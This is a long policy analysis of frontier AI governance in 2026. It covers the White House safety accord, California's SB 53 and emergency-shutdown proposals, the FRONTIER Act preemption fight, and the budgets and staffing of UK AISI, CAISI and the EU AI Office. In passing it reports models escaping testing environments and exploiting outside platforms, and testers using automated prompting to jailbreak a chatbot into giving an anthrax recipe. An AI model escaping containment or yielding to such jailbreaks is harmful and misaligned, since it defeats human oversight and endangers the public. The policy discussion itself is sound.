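President Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for any tendency to hack into systems without permission. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company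 fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he suggested a committee of about ten people would oversee it. But according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the document contains no penalties, supervising agency or detailed standards for what an auditor must test. A company could therefore keep its promise even if it hired a friendly auditor and set it an easy task.

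Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump also said the companies that signed the accord would be "policing each other". They have agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, but racing competitors have a shared interest in standards that are easy to meet. The accord may matter more as a draft of future law than as a voluntary commitment. It leaves open the possibility that legislators will eventually make its steps compulsory, and the companies would find it awkward to oppose measures they have already signed.

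California's SB 53 makes a large frontier developer's safety promises legally binding but doesn't set their content. The developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to a summary by the Assembly privacy committee, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if it doesn't. According to the committee's analysis of the bill, developers only have to describe whether and how they assess, reduce and manage catastrophic risk.

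If the law requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, officials can enforce it without deciding whether a framework is any good. They only need to compare what the company did with what it wrote. But this gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to two months of testing breaks the law if it stops after six weeks, while one that commits to "appropriate testing" might satisfy the law with one week.

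SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* set out in June 2025. Newsom had asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Under this approach, the state lets companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, but makes them disclose enough for others to check it. The report accepts modelling, simulations, the history of other industries and past harm as evidence. It also recommends policies that generate more evidence.

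Bommasani was one of the report's two lead writers, so he and his critics had arrived at a similar first step, though they disagreed about how much evidence later steps would need.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement laws like SB 53, explains how disclosure should ease the evidence dilemma. Companies' frameworks and incident reports give legislators facts for writing the next set of rules. According to the report, three early decisions are still likely to shape California's system for years: which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be and which incident reports to examine first.

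The approach fails if nobody verifies what companies disclose. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their internal risk assessments every quarter, even when nothing has changed. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, welcomes the law's narrow scope but warns that the summaries could become a formality unless officials analyse them, and that legislators might then turn to stricter regulation.

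The European Commission asked 13 independent experts to write the EU Code of Practice. More than 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups contributed, and the Commission published the Code in July 2025. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

The AI Office has to judge a developer's risk tiers and safety margins, and also check that the developer kept to them. For example, it might have to notice that a risk model leaves out a likely kind of attack. This requires staff who could have done the analysis themselves.

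By autumn 2026 Newsom wanted California to have much stronger powers. In September he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). A panel of four experts advised on the resulting recommendations, which he released on 18 November.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main options. The state would set baseline standards, and independent organisations would test models throughout training and deployment. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

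Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model, to order a shutdown. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and lift the order when the danger has passed. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

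These conditions are sensible but very hard for the official on duty to apply. The official might have a few hours to decide whether a model is attacking a power company on its own or under a criminal's direction, and whether blocking one account would stop the attack. Shutting down the whole model by mistake would cut off every hospital and business that relies on it. An order to the developer also does not affect copies that other people have already downloaded.

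The cap on self-improvement raises the evidence dilemma again because nobody knows at what point automated AI research becomes dangerous. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. California could start with this disclosure rule. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that any intervention should be cheap or clearly beneficial even if the feared risk proves unlikely, and should not create a regulator that is likely to be misused. The disclosure rule easily meets both tests. A permanent power to cap research might meet them too, depending on who holds it and what evidence they need before using it.

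To justify the proposals, the governor's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. This evidence arrived before any catastrophe, so a supporter of the 2024 veto could say that waiting worked. But nothing guaranteed that the evidence would come first, and California still has no power to shut a model down. The recommendations need legislation, which Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue after taking office in January.

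### Who writes the detail

A law can state a broad principle, such as "take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm", or a specific rule, such as "run this test and don't release a model that scores above 60". A broad principle can cover dangers nobody has thought of yet, but a company can't be sure in advance what it requires. A specific rule is easy to follow and check, but it may be useless once models change. Most frontier AI laws start with a broad duty, so someone else has to supply the specifics.

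If the legislature decides what developers must do, voters can hold legislators responsible, but every correction needs a new law. An agency can move faster if it has the staff and the legal authority. That authority became less secure in the United States when the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright* (2024). Under Chevron, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. If Congress required "adequate" safeguards and an agency interpreted that to include a particular test, a developer could try to persuade a judge that the law doesn't require the test.

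Congress can reduce this problem by expressly giving the agency the power to define "adequate", but the drafters have to think of it beforehand. *Loper Bright* applies only to federal law, so if a California agency set standards under a state statute, courts would apply California's own rules on deference.

Legislators can also leave the detail to a standards body, where experts, many of them from industry, agree on technical requirements. The EU chose this for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The duties for these systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but the standards meant to explain them weren't ready, so in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties. Postponement would spare companies from guessing what compliance meant, but it would leave the public without the protection in the meantime. The EU avoided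 this problem for frontier models by using a code of practice, which took less than a year to write.

SB 53 leaves most of the detail to the companies, which gets the law working quickly because they already have frameworks.

Vague wording can also undermine a duty after it takes effect. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and suggests that uncertainty about the reporting duty's scope may be part of the reason.

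### What a draft bill forces its authors to decide

Unlike a policy paper, a bill that calls for oversight must say who will do it. When the Center for AI Policy showed its model legislation to officials, one of the most frequent questions was which department would run the proposed new office. Its staff studied the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. They also considered NIST, the standards agency, but its employees told them that it wasn't a regulator and didn't want to enforce AI safety rules. They concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office, which Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024.

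A draft bill from June 2026 would put CAISI in charge of overseeing frontier developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The companies' work with CAISI is currently voluntary.

The Center's co-founder also wanted to make frontier developers insure themselves against the harm they might cause, which was harder to write into law. The drafters had to set a minimum amount of cover and decide how much of a loss the developer would pay itself, which harms an insurer could exclude, and what would happen if one enormous claim bankrupted the insurer. They never found a satisfactory minimum. Nobody can easily price cover for a disaster without some estimate of how likely it is. Drafting the clause exposed this gap in the evidence, which a general recommendation would have hidden.

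The Center's director advises researchers to be similarly specific even when they aren't writing bills. One example is a proposal for the Department of Energy to hire three full-time staff to collect yearly reports on where certain AI chips are. Three may be the wrong number, but critics can dispute it and officials can work out the cost. But a precise number may look better supported than it is, and may stay in the law because changing it is too much trouble.

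### The FRONTIER Act and the fight over preemption

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, these developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent verification organisations. The bill would add federal enforcement to much of what SB 53 already requires. It would also require outside review, which SB 53 does not.

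The bill leaves testing methods to the verifiers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of verification, praises the bill for setting one standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", without writing a specific test into law. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

The main dispute is over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The bill as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This would probably block the extra auditing and reporting that California proposed in November. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would set minimum federal rules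 and leave more protective state laws in force.

Supporters of a ceiling want companies to follow one set of rules. Representative Erin Houchin, who backed the June draft, warned of falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as MeriTalk reports in *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue.

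Complying with many different laws costs money, but these figures overstate the case for a ceiling on frontier safety rules. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers state AI laws in general. Many of the 131 laws concern other subjects, which the FRONTIER Act would not affect. The three states with frontier safety laws have very similar ones, so a ceiling would not yet remove many differences. More could develop if California adopts its November proposals and other states don't.

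Opponents don't trust Congress to keep up. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that states have protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, also opposes limits on states' power to keep working people safe. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or at least treat it as a minimum standard, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

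Uncertainty about the risks favours a floor in one respect, because if Congress sets a duty too low, a state can raise it and other states can see what happens. Congress has already borrowed from such experiments. The June draft defined catastrophic risk in almost the same words as SB 53. But a floor doesn't resolve Ball's worry about lock-in, because no state can relax a federal duty that turns out to be useless.

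The June draft partly addressed this by having the transparency and audit duties, and the broadest limits on states, expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date forces legislators to look at the evidence again. But it could also end the reporting just as officials had collected enough reports to learn from them, and a deadlocked Congress might let a good law lapse.

OpenAI has proposed a compromise called "reverse federalism". The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as writing recent and pending state laws, including California's, New York's and Illinois's, into federal law and then preempting the states. The public would keep the protections the states have already passed, and companies would have one set of rules. But states could no longer respond to new evidence themselves, so any later correction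 would have to come from Congress.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reported on 4 December 2026 that lawmakers still hadn't agreed on whether federal law should override state AI laws.

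Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. As Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. He thinks a strong AI bill would struggle to get that many votes, but sees signs that whistleblower protections, compulsory incident reporting and kill switches might get them.

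## Money, staff and technical expertise in government

Whatever Congress decides about preemption, officials will have to read what developers send them, repeat some of the tests and argue with engineers about the results. For frontier models, most of that work falls to UK AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office. Resources differ widely between the three bodies, and published figures for any one of them also vary widely.

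### What each body has

UK AISI has by far the most money. Mint puts its yearly budget at about £66 million and reports that it received £240 million from the government in 2025. These figures are consistent if the £240 million covers three or four years. A 2026 New York Times article carried by The Indian Express gives a figure of £360 million, which is probably everything the government has committed since 2023.

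Reported staff numbers for UK AISI differ. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, UK AISI said in August 2025 that it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. The New York Times article says roughly 100, which may count only the technical staff.

CAISI received $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 through fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Some sources give a figure of about $15 million, which includes a loan from a federal technology fund. A loan is a poor way to pay for permanent staff, because the centre may have to repay it from later budgets.

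For the EU, the main confusion is between the whole AI Office and the unit that supervises frontier models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The other teams have jobs such as promoting robotics. Other counts of the safety unit are 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and 37 (tportal, *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Staff turnover could explain most of these differences.

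| Body | What the figure counts | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Yearly budget | About £66 million (about $88 million) | 2026 | Mint |
| UK AISI | All staff | About 250, of whom about 90 technical | August 2025 | Transformer |
| UK AISI | Employees, perhaps only technical ones | Roughly 100 | 2026 | The Indian Express |
| CAISI | Yearly appropriation, without the loan | $10 million | Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | FedScoop |
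| EU AI Office | Funding, compared with the £100 million UK AISI began with | €46.5 million | September 2025 | Transformer |
| EU AI Office | All staff | 145 | July 2026 | Soares |
| EU AI Office | AI safety unit | 38 | July 2026 | Soares |
| EU AI Office | AI safety unit | Over 40 | Before August 2026 | Pisonero Hernández |

UK AISI's budget is almost nine times CAISI's, but UK AISI has no regulatory power. Only one of the three bodies can fine a developer, and it has about 40 people working on frontier models.

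### How a shortage changes the work

New York Times reporters watched four UK AISI experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, but the experts then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe. An inspector without those skills would have seen only the refusal and passed the chatbot.

Tests like this take time, so any office with a fixed staff has to choose which models to test. Consider a hypothetical office with 25 technical reviewers who each work 44 weeks a year, for a total of 1,100 person-weeks, in a year when developers release 30 relevant models. Reading a developer's report takes three people four weeks, and running an independent evaluation takes ten people eight weeks. Reading all 30 reports uses 360 person-weeks. The remaining 740 are enough for nine evaluations, so the office has only the developer's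 account of the other 21 models. Two investigations that each occupy five people for half the year would reduce the number of evaluations to six.

Slow review of developers' reports also leaves the public exposed for longer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer submits its report on a model by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. The AI Act doesn't make the developer wait for a response. If the AI Office takes four months to find a gap in the report, people will have been using the model for about four months by then. UK AISI, by contrast, released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model.

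A cheap test can also underestimate what a model can do. Gardhouse and colleagues cite UK AISI research from March 2026 in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers gave them a bigger budget. A regulator that stops early to save money may therefore clear a model that a determined criminal could get much more out of. UK AISI has priority access to national supercomputers, but Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the AI Office will get computing power. They warn against relying on commercial cloud companies for tests that involve sensitive data. Some of those companies also build the models being tested.

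The shortage also affects how the AI Office uses its legal powers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes two ways the office could start using them. It could ask every company that signed the Code to show how it is keeping its commitments, or it could wait for a specific failure. Routine requests would reveal problems earlier, but staff would have to read the replies, and Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 developers as signatories. Touzet wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That is sensible triage, but it leaves smaller developers mostly unwatched, including any that has cheaply distilled a dangerous model.

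A New York Times investigation from September, based on more than 20 interviews, found that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement of the EU AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Fears about competitiveness also slowed the Act down, and the law generally exempts tests that a company runs before releasing a model, which more inspectors wouldn't have changed.

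### How many people the EU needs

*EU blir världens AI-polis*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people, but gives no calculation. Christoph cites a similar recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain, for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work. Eight think tanks later asked for 160 staff in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

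Others have suggested similar numbers. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice proposed 100 staff for the safety unit and 200 in total to implement the AI Act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already asked for at least 200 across the safety and compliance units. At that time, the office had about 85 staff, around 30 of whom worked on the Act, according to an article in the European Business Review.

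These proposals all come from people who want the law enforced vigorously, and may have influenced one another. The size of METR, a private organisation that tests frontier models, provides a rough check. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it employs 30 people and works almost entirely on one kind of danger, what models can do when they act on their own. The Code names four systemic risks. If each needed a team as large as METR, the EU would need 120 people, plus staff to open investigations and answer companies' lawyers. METR also does research that a regulator could borrow, so 120 may be too high for the testing alone. Still, 150 looks like a reasonable order of magnitude, and 38 looks far too small for an office to check companies' claims itself.

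The Commission has asked for 38 more people. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes the expansion as already happening, but Soares reports that it depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have 76 people.

### Why hiring is hard

Pay is the obvious problem. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for senior technical jobs, converted to US dollars:

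| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

The company figures leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary. EU salaries are somewhat better than they look, because EU staff pay very little tax. Even so, the best-paid person on the EU scale earns less before tax than the worst-paid on the British one. No government will match the companies' pay, but the EU could plausibly match Britain's.

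The EU's hiring procedures make things worse. They take several months, and Transformer reports that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following September. According to tportal, the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety.

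Commission staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small and that people in it often prefer to work in the United States or a European AI hub such as London or Paris rather than in Brussels. Security clearance can be an obstacle in any country, because testing a model's knowledge of weapons may require secret information. Background checks add months to hiring and tend to exclude foreigners. UK AISI reduces the problem by opening many of its technical jobs to nearly all nationalities.

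American officials face the same pay gap. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. Those experts also can't be sure the job will last. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes Representative Jay Obernolte as saying it is "unhealthy" for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". CAISI kept many of its functions when Trump took office, but its name and mission changed, and recruits can't know what the next president will want.

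### Tours of duty and special pay

Governments have had some success recruiting people by asking for only a few years of their careers. Kratsios wants CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and some UK AISI staff use the same phrase. Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, well above normal civil service rates.

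Britain's results are the best evidence that this approach works. UK AISI started in 2023 and grew to around 250 people in under two years. Its hires include Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Ian Hogarth, its chair, credits a structure that freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

The effect of special pay on UK AISI's recruitment is hard to isolate, because the institute also had more money, a London office, few limits on nationality and no law to enforce, any of which could have attracted researchers. At least two people left the EU's AI Office for UK AISI in 2025, which suggests that pay and conditions matter. But Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from UK AISI to Brussels, and the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds during 2024.

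Fellowships place outside specialists in government for a year or two and let an agency try people out without a long hiring process. The Biden administration used them as part of a drive to recruit AI specialists, which had brought in more than 200 people by July 2024. The drive showed that government can attract specialists, but the number hired is little evidence of what they achieved. Many new federal employees are on probation, with weak protection against dismissal, and the Trump administration dismissed large numbers of them across government in early 2025. Temporary staff also leave just as they have learned how a particular company writes its reports.

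### The fight over CAISI's budget

In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, to put CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year (House Science Committee, *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, 2026). He then withdrew the amendment and acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needs.

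Nobody on the committee seems to have thought $100 million was too much. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have voted for it. The Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million, but not in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill". He was probably thinking of CutGo, House Republican leaders' expectation that a bill authorising new spending will cut an existing authorisation by the same amount. Raising CAISI's figure to $100 million would then mean cutting a further $80 million a year from other authorisations.

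At the same meeting, according to the House Science Committee, members added research into how models reach their answers and a duty to track AI systems that carry out AI research on their own to CAISI's tasks. Obernolte withdrew another amendment that would have lifted a cap on how many technical experts the centre may hire, so CAISI would have more work while the cap stayed in place.

A budget of $20 million would be double CAISI's present $10 million but less than a quarter of UK AISI's. If a tester costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 testers and leaves nothing for computing. A budget of $100 million could pay for 200 testers and leave $50 million for computing. Some of that money might be wasted if the centre can't hire quickly enough, which is a reason to increase the budget over several years.

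Authorisation also only permits spending. A separate set of committees decides how much an agency gets, and in May the House version of the 2027 spending bill cut the budget of CAISI's parent, NIST, by $160 million to around $1 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). That cut is 16 times CAISI's whole budget. A CAISI authorised to receive $100 million could easily end up competing for funding with the rest of a shrinking NIST.

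Some people who usually oppose new bureaucracy also support a larger CAISI. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine, City Journal, argues that the centre has the right focus but too little capacity. Kratsios agrees that it needs more resources, but he mainly wants it to develop standards, which takes fewer people than testing every important model.

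### What happened to earlier mandates

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Stanford researchers Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho checked whether US agencies had carried out their earlier AI duties. They split two executive orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020 into 45 requirements, searched public records for evidence of each, and could verify fewer than 40% as implemented.

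They also checked whether up to 220 agencies had published a list of their own AI uses. Nearly half had not, including some that clearly used AI. An earlier version of the work, from December 2022, found that 88% of the agencies examined had not published a required plan describing their authority to regulate AI.

The method probably undercounts what agencies have done, because an agency can act without announcing it. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and had inside access, also found problems. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of 23 large agencies had made their lists, and that 15 of those lists were incomplete or inaccurate.

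Later evidence is more encouraging. GAO reported in September 2024 that agencies had fully met all 13 management and staffing requirements it reviewed from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. These had deadlines within about five months, and most involved setting up a committee or issuing guidance, which an existing office can do. Presidential attention probably helped too. But the results didn't last despite prompt implementation, because Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

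These duties were all easier than judging a frontier model. If many agencies couldn't accurately list the software they used, legislators shouldn't assume that an agency will be able to check a developer's biological risk assessment just because a statute requires it to.

### Sharing the testing

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have also set up institutes to study AI safety. Most of them need to know the same things about the same few models, so it would be wasteful for each to build every test from scratch.

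In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as do the EU, Japan and South Korea. Christoph describes the network as developing shared approaches to evaluation methods and documentation. Its members have had several teams run the same tests on models that anyone can download, partly to see whether their results match. Countries can also share experience of running an institute. Leung visited Australian leaders in 2025, and Australia opened its own centre the next year.

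Sharing methods is much easier than sharing models or results. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get early access to Mythos, so the other institutes had to rely on what it published. UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Governments have good reason not to circulate instructions for breaking a model's safeguards, but partners that see only the conclusions can't check them.

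A regulator also needs evidence it can defend. If the AI Office ordered a company to withdraw a model because of a confidential British test, the company would ask to see the test. The office could use the British result to decide where to look, but would then have to repeat enough of the work to support its own decision. Pooling therefore saves more effort in finding problems than in enforcing the law. It also means that one flawed test could mislead ten governments at once.

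Politics limits international cooperation. Finland and Norway have proposed an international monitoring body for AI safety, and Uuk reports that 20 more countries have signed the proposal and that the EU supports it. Virkkunen has promised to keep working towards an international agreement despite American resistance. The companies with the most capable models are mostly American, so a body without US participation would struggle to get access to the models it was supposed to monitor.

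### Whether bigger agencies would help

Economists have long warned that regulators can come to serve the companies they regulate. George Stigler made the classic argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry puts more effort than anyone else into influencing its regulator's decisions because it cares most about them. A large AI agency would be worth influencing. OpenAI or Google can afford lawyers to deal with 150 officials, while a small competitor may not be able to, and the biggest companies might come to like rules that keep rivals out.

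Tours of duty add to this danger, because someone who expects to return to an AI company in two years has a reason not to offend it. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining UK AISI, which removed one conflict of interest at considerable personal cost. A government can require officials to sell such stakes, and can ban them from examining a recent or future employer. But strict bans shrink an already small pool of candidates, and the best testers will usually have worked for one of a handful of companies.

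A small agency can also be captured. Even honest officials have to accept a company's explanation of its model if they can't run their own tests. Hiring more experts reduces this dependence but gives the industry more people to lobby. For an office with 38 people, the dependence seems the more pressing problem.

The other objection is that a bigger agency will find more things to forbid or delay. Dean Ball's account of voluntary American testing turning into unpublished licensing lends this some support, and an agency with spare staff may well look for more work. But experience with medicines suggests that having too few officials can also cause delay. From 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration used fees from companies to hire more reviewers. GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months to 14 between 1993 and 2001. The fees also made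 the agency more dependent on the industry's money, which supports the worry about capture. The comparison with AI is limited, because a drug can't go on sale until the agency approves it, whereas the AI Act and California's SB 53 let a developer release its model before officials have finished their review.

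## Access to models, influence and political independence

An agency can have excellent testers and early access to a model and still change nothing, because others decide whether to act on its findings. CAISI was in this position for much of 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But no company or federal agency has to act on what they find.

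### What happened to CAISI in 2026

In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. The White House removed Burns four days later, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman, who already ran NIST, CAISI's parent body, then became acting director as well.

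On 5 May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the description of these agreements from its website without explanation, though CAISI seems to have continued testing models.

In June the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, citing the Wall Street Journal). CAISI's earlier public work included an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help attackers. But publishing was one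 of CAISI's few ways to put pressure on developers.

The same month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The controls led Anthropic to take its models offline, probably because a model on the internet has users all over the world.

CAISI had little to do with this decision, although the department it belongs to formally made it. Transformer describes a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and former AI adviser David Sacks. Politico named seven officials who took part in discussions when the White House first responded to Mythos, and none of them worked for CAISI. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic. His staff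 also seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, but their results apparently had little effect.

The decision may have been right even if CAISI played only a marginal role. Elected leaders have to weigh diplomacy and trade alongside test results, and intelligence agencies may have known things that CAISI didn't. But outsiders can't easily tell why the government acted. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions the model's advanced cyber capabilities, while Financial Express cites a report of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and both may have mattered. A published CAISI assessment would at least have shown how strong the security argument was.

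In late September, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. For now, the order defines the new term as the same technologies that federal law already calls AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISI was then renamed but gained no new powers.

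By November, a White House office had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The story relies on two anonymous former officials and doesn't name the office. CAISI still had no permanent director and still wasn't publishing its research.

### How voluntary access works

NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave CAISI access to major new models before and after their release. CAISI tests the models and gives the developers feedback they can use to fix weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

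In May 2026 the administration considered a draft executive order that, according to The Next Web, would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump rejected the draft on 21 May because he feared it would weaken America's lead in AI. On 2 June he signed a voluntary version, Executive Order 14409.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) lets a developer ask whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model", which depends on whether the model's hacking ability exceeds a classified threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The public would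 presumably get the model later.

Access comes with conditions that protect the developer, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, leaks by insiders and what officials may do with the model. In return, officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so developers may not see the full results.

Thirty days isn't much time for a thorough test. If an evaluation takes ten people eight weeks, as in the earlier hypothetical office, finishing it in 30 days would take about 19 people working on one model. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could pass this review and still help someone make a biological weapon.

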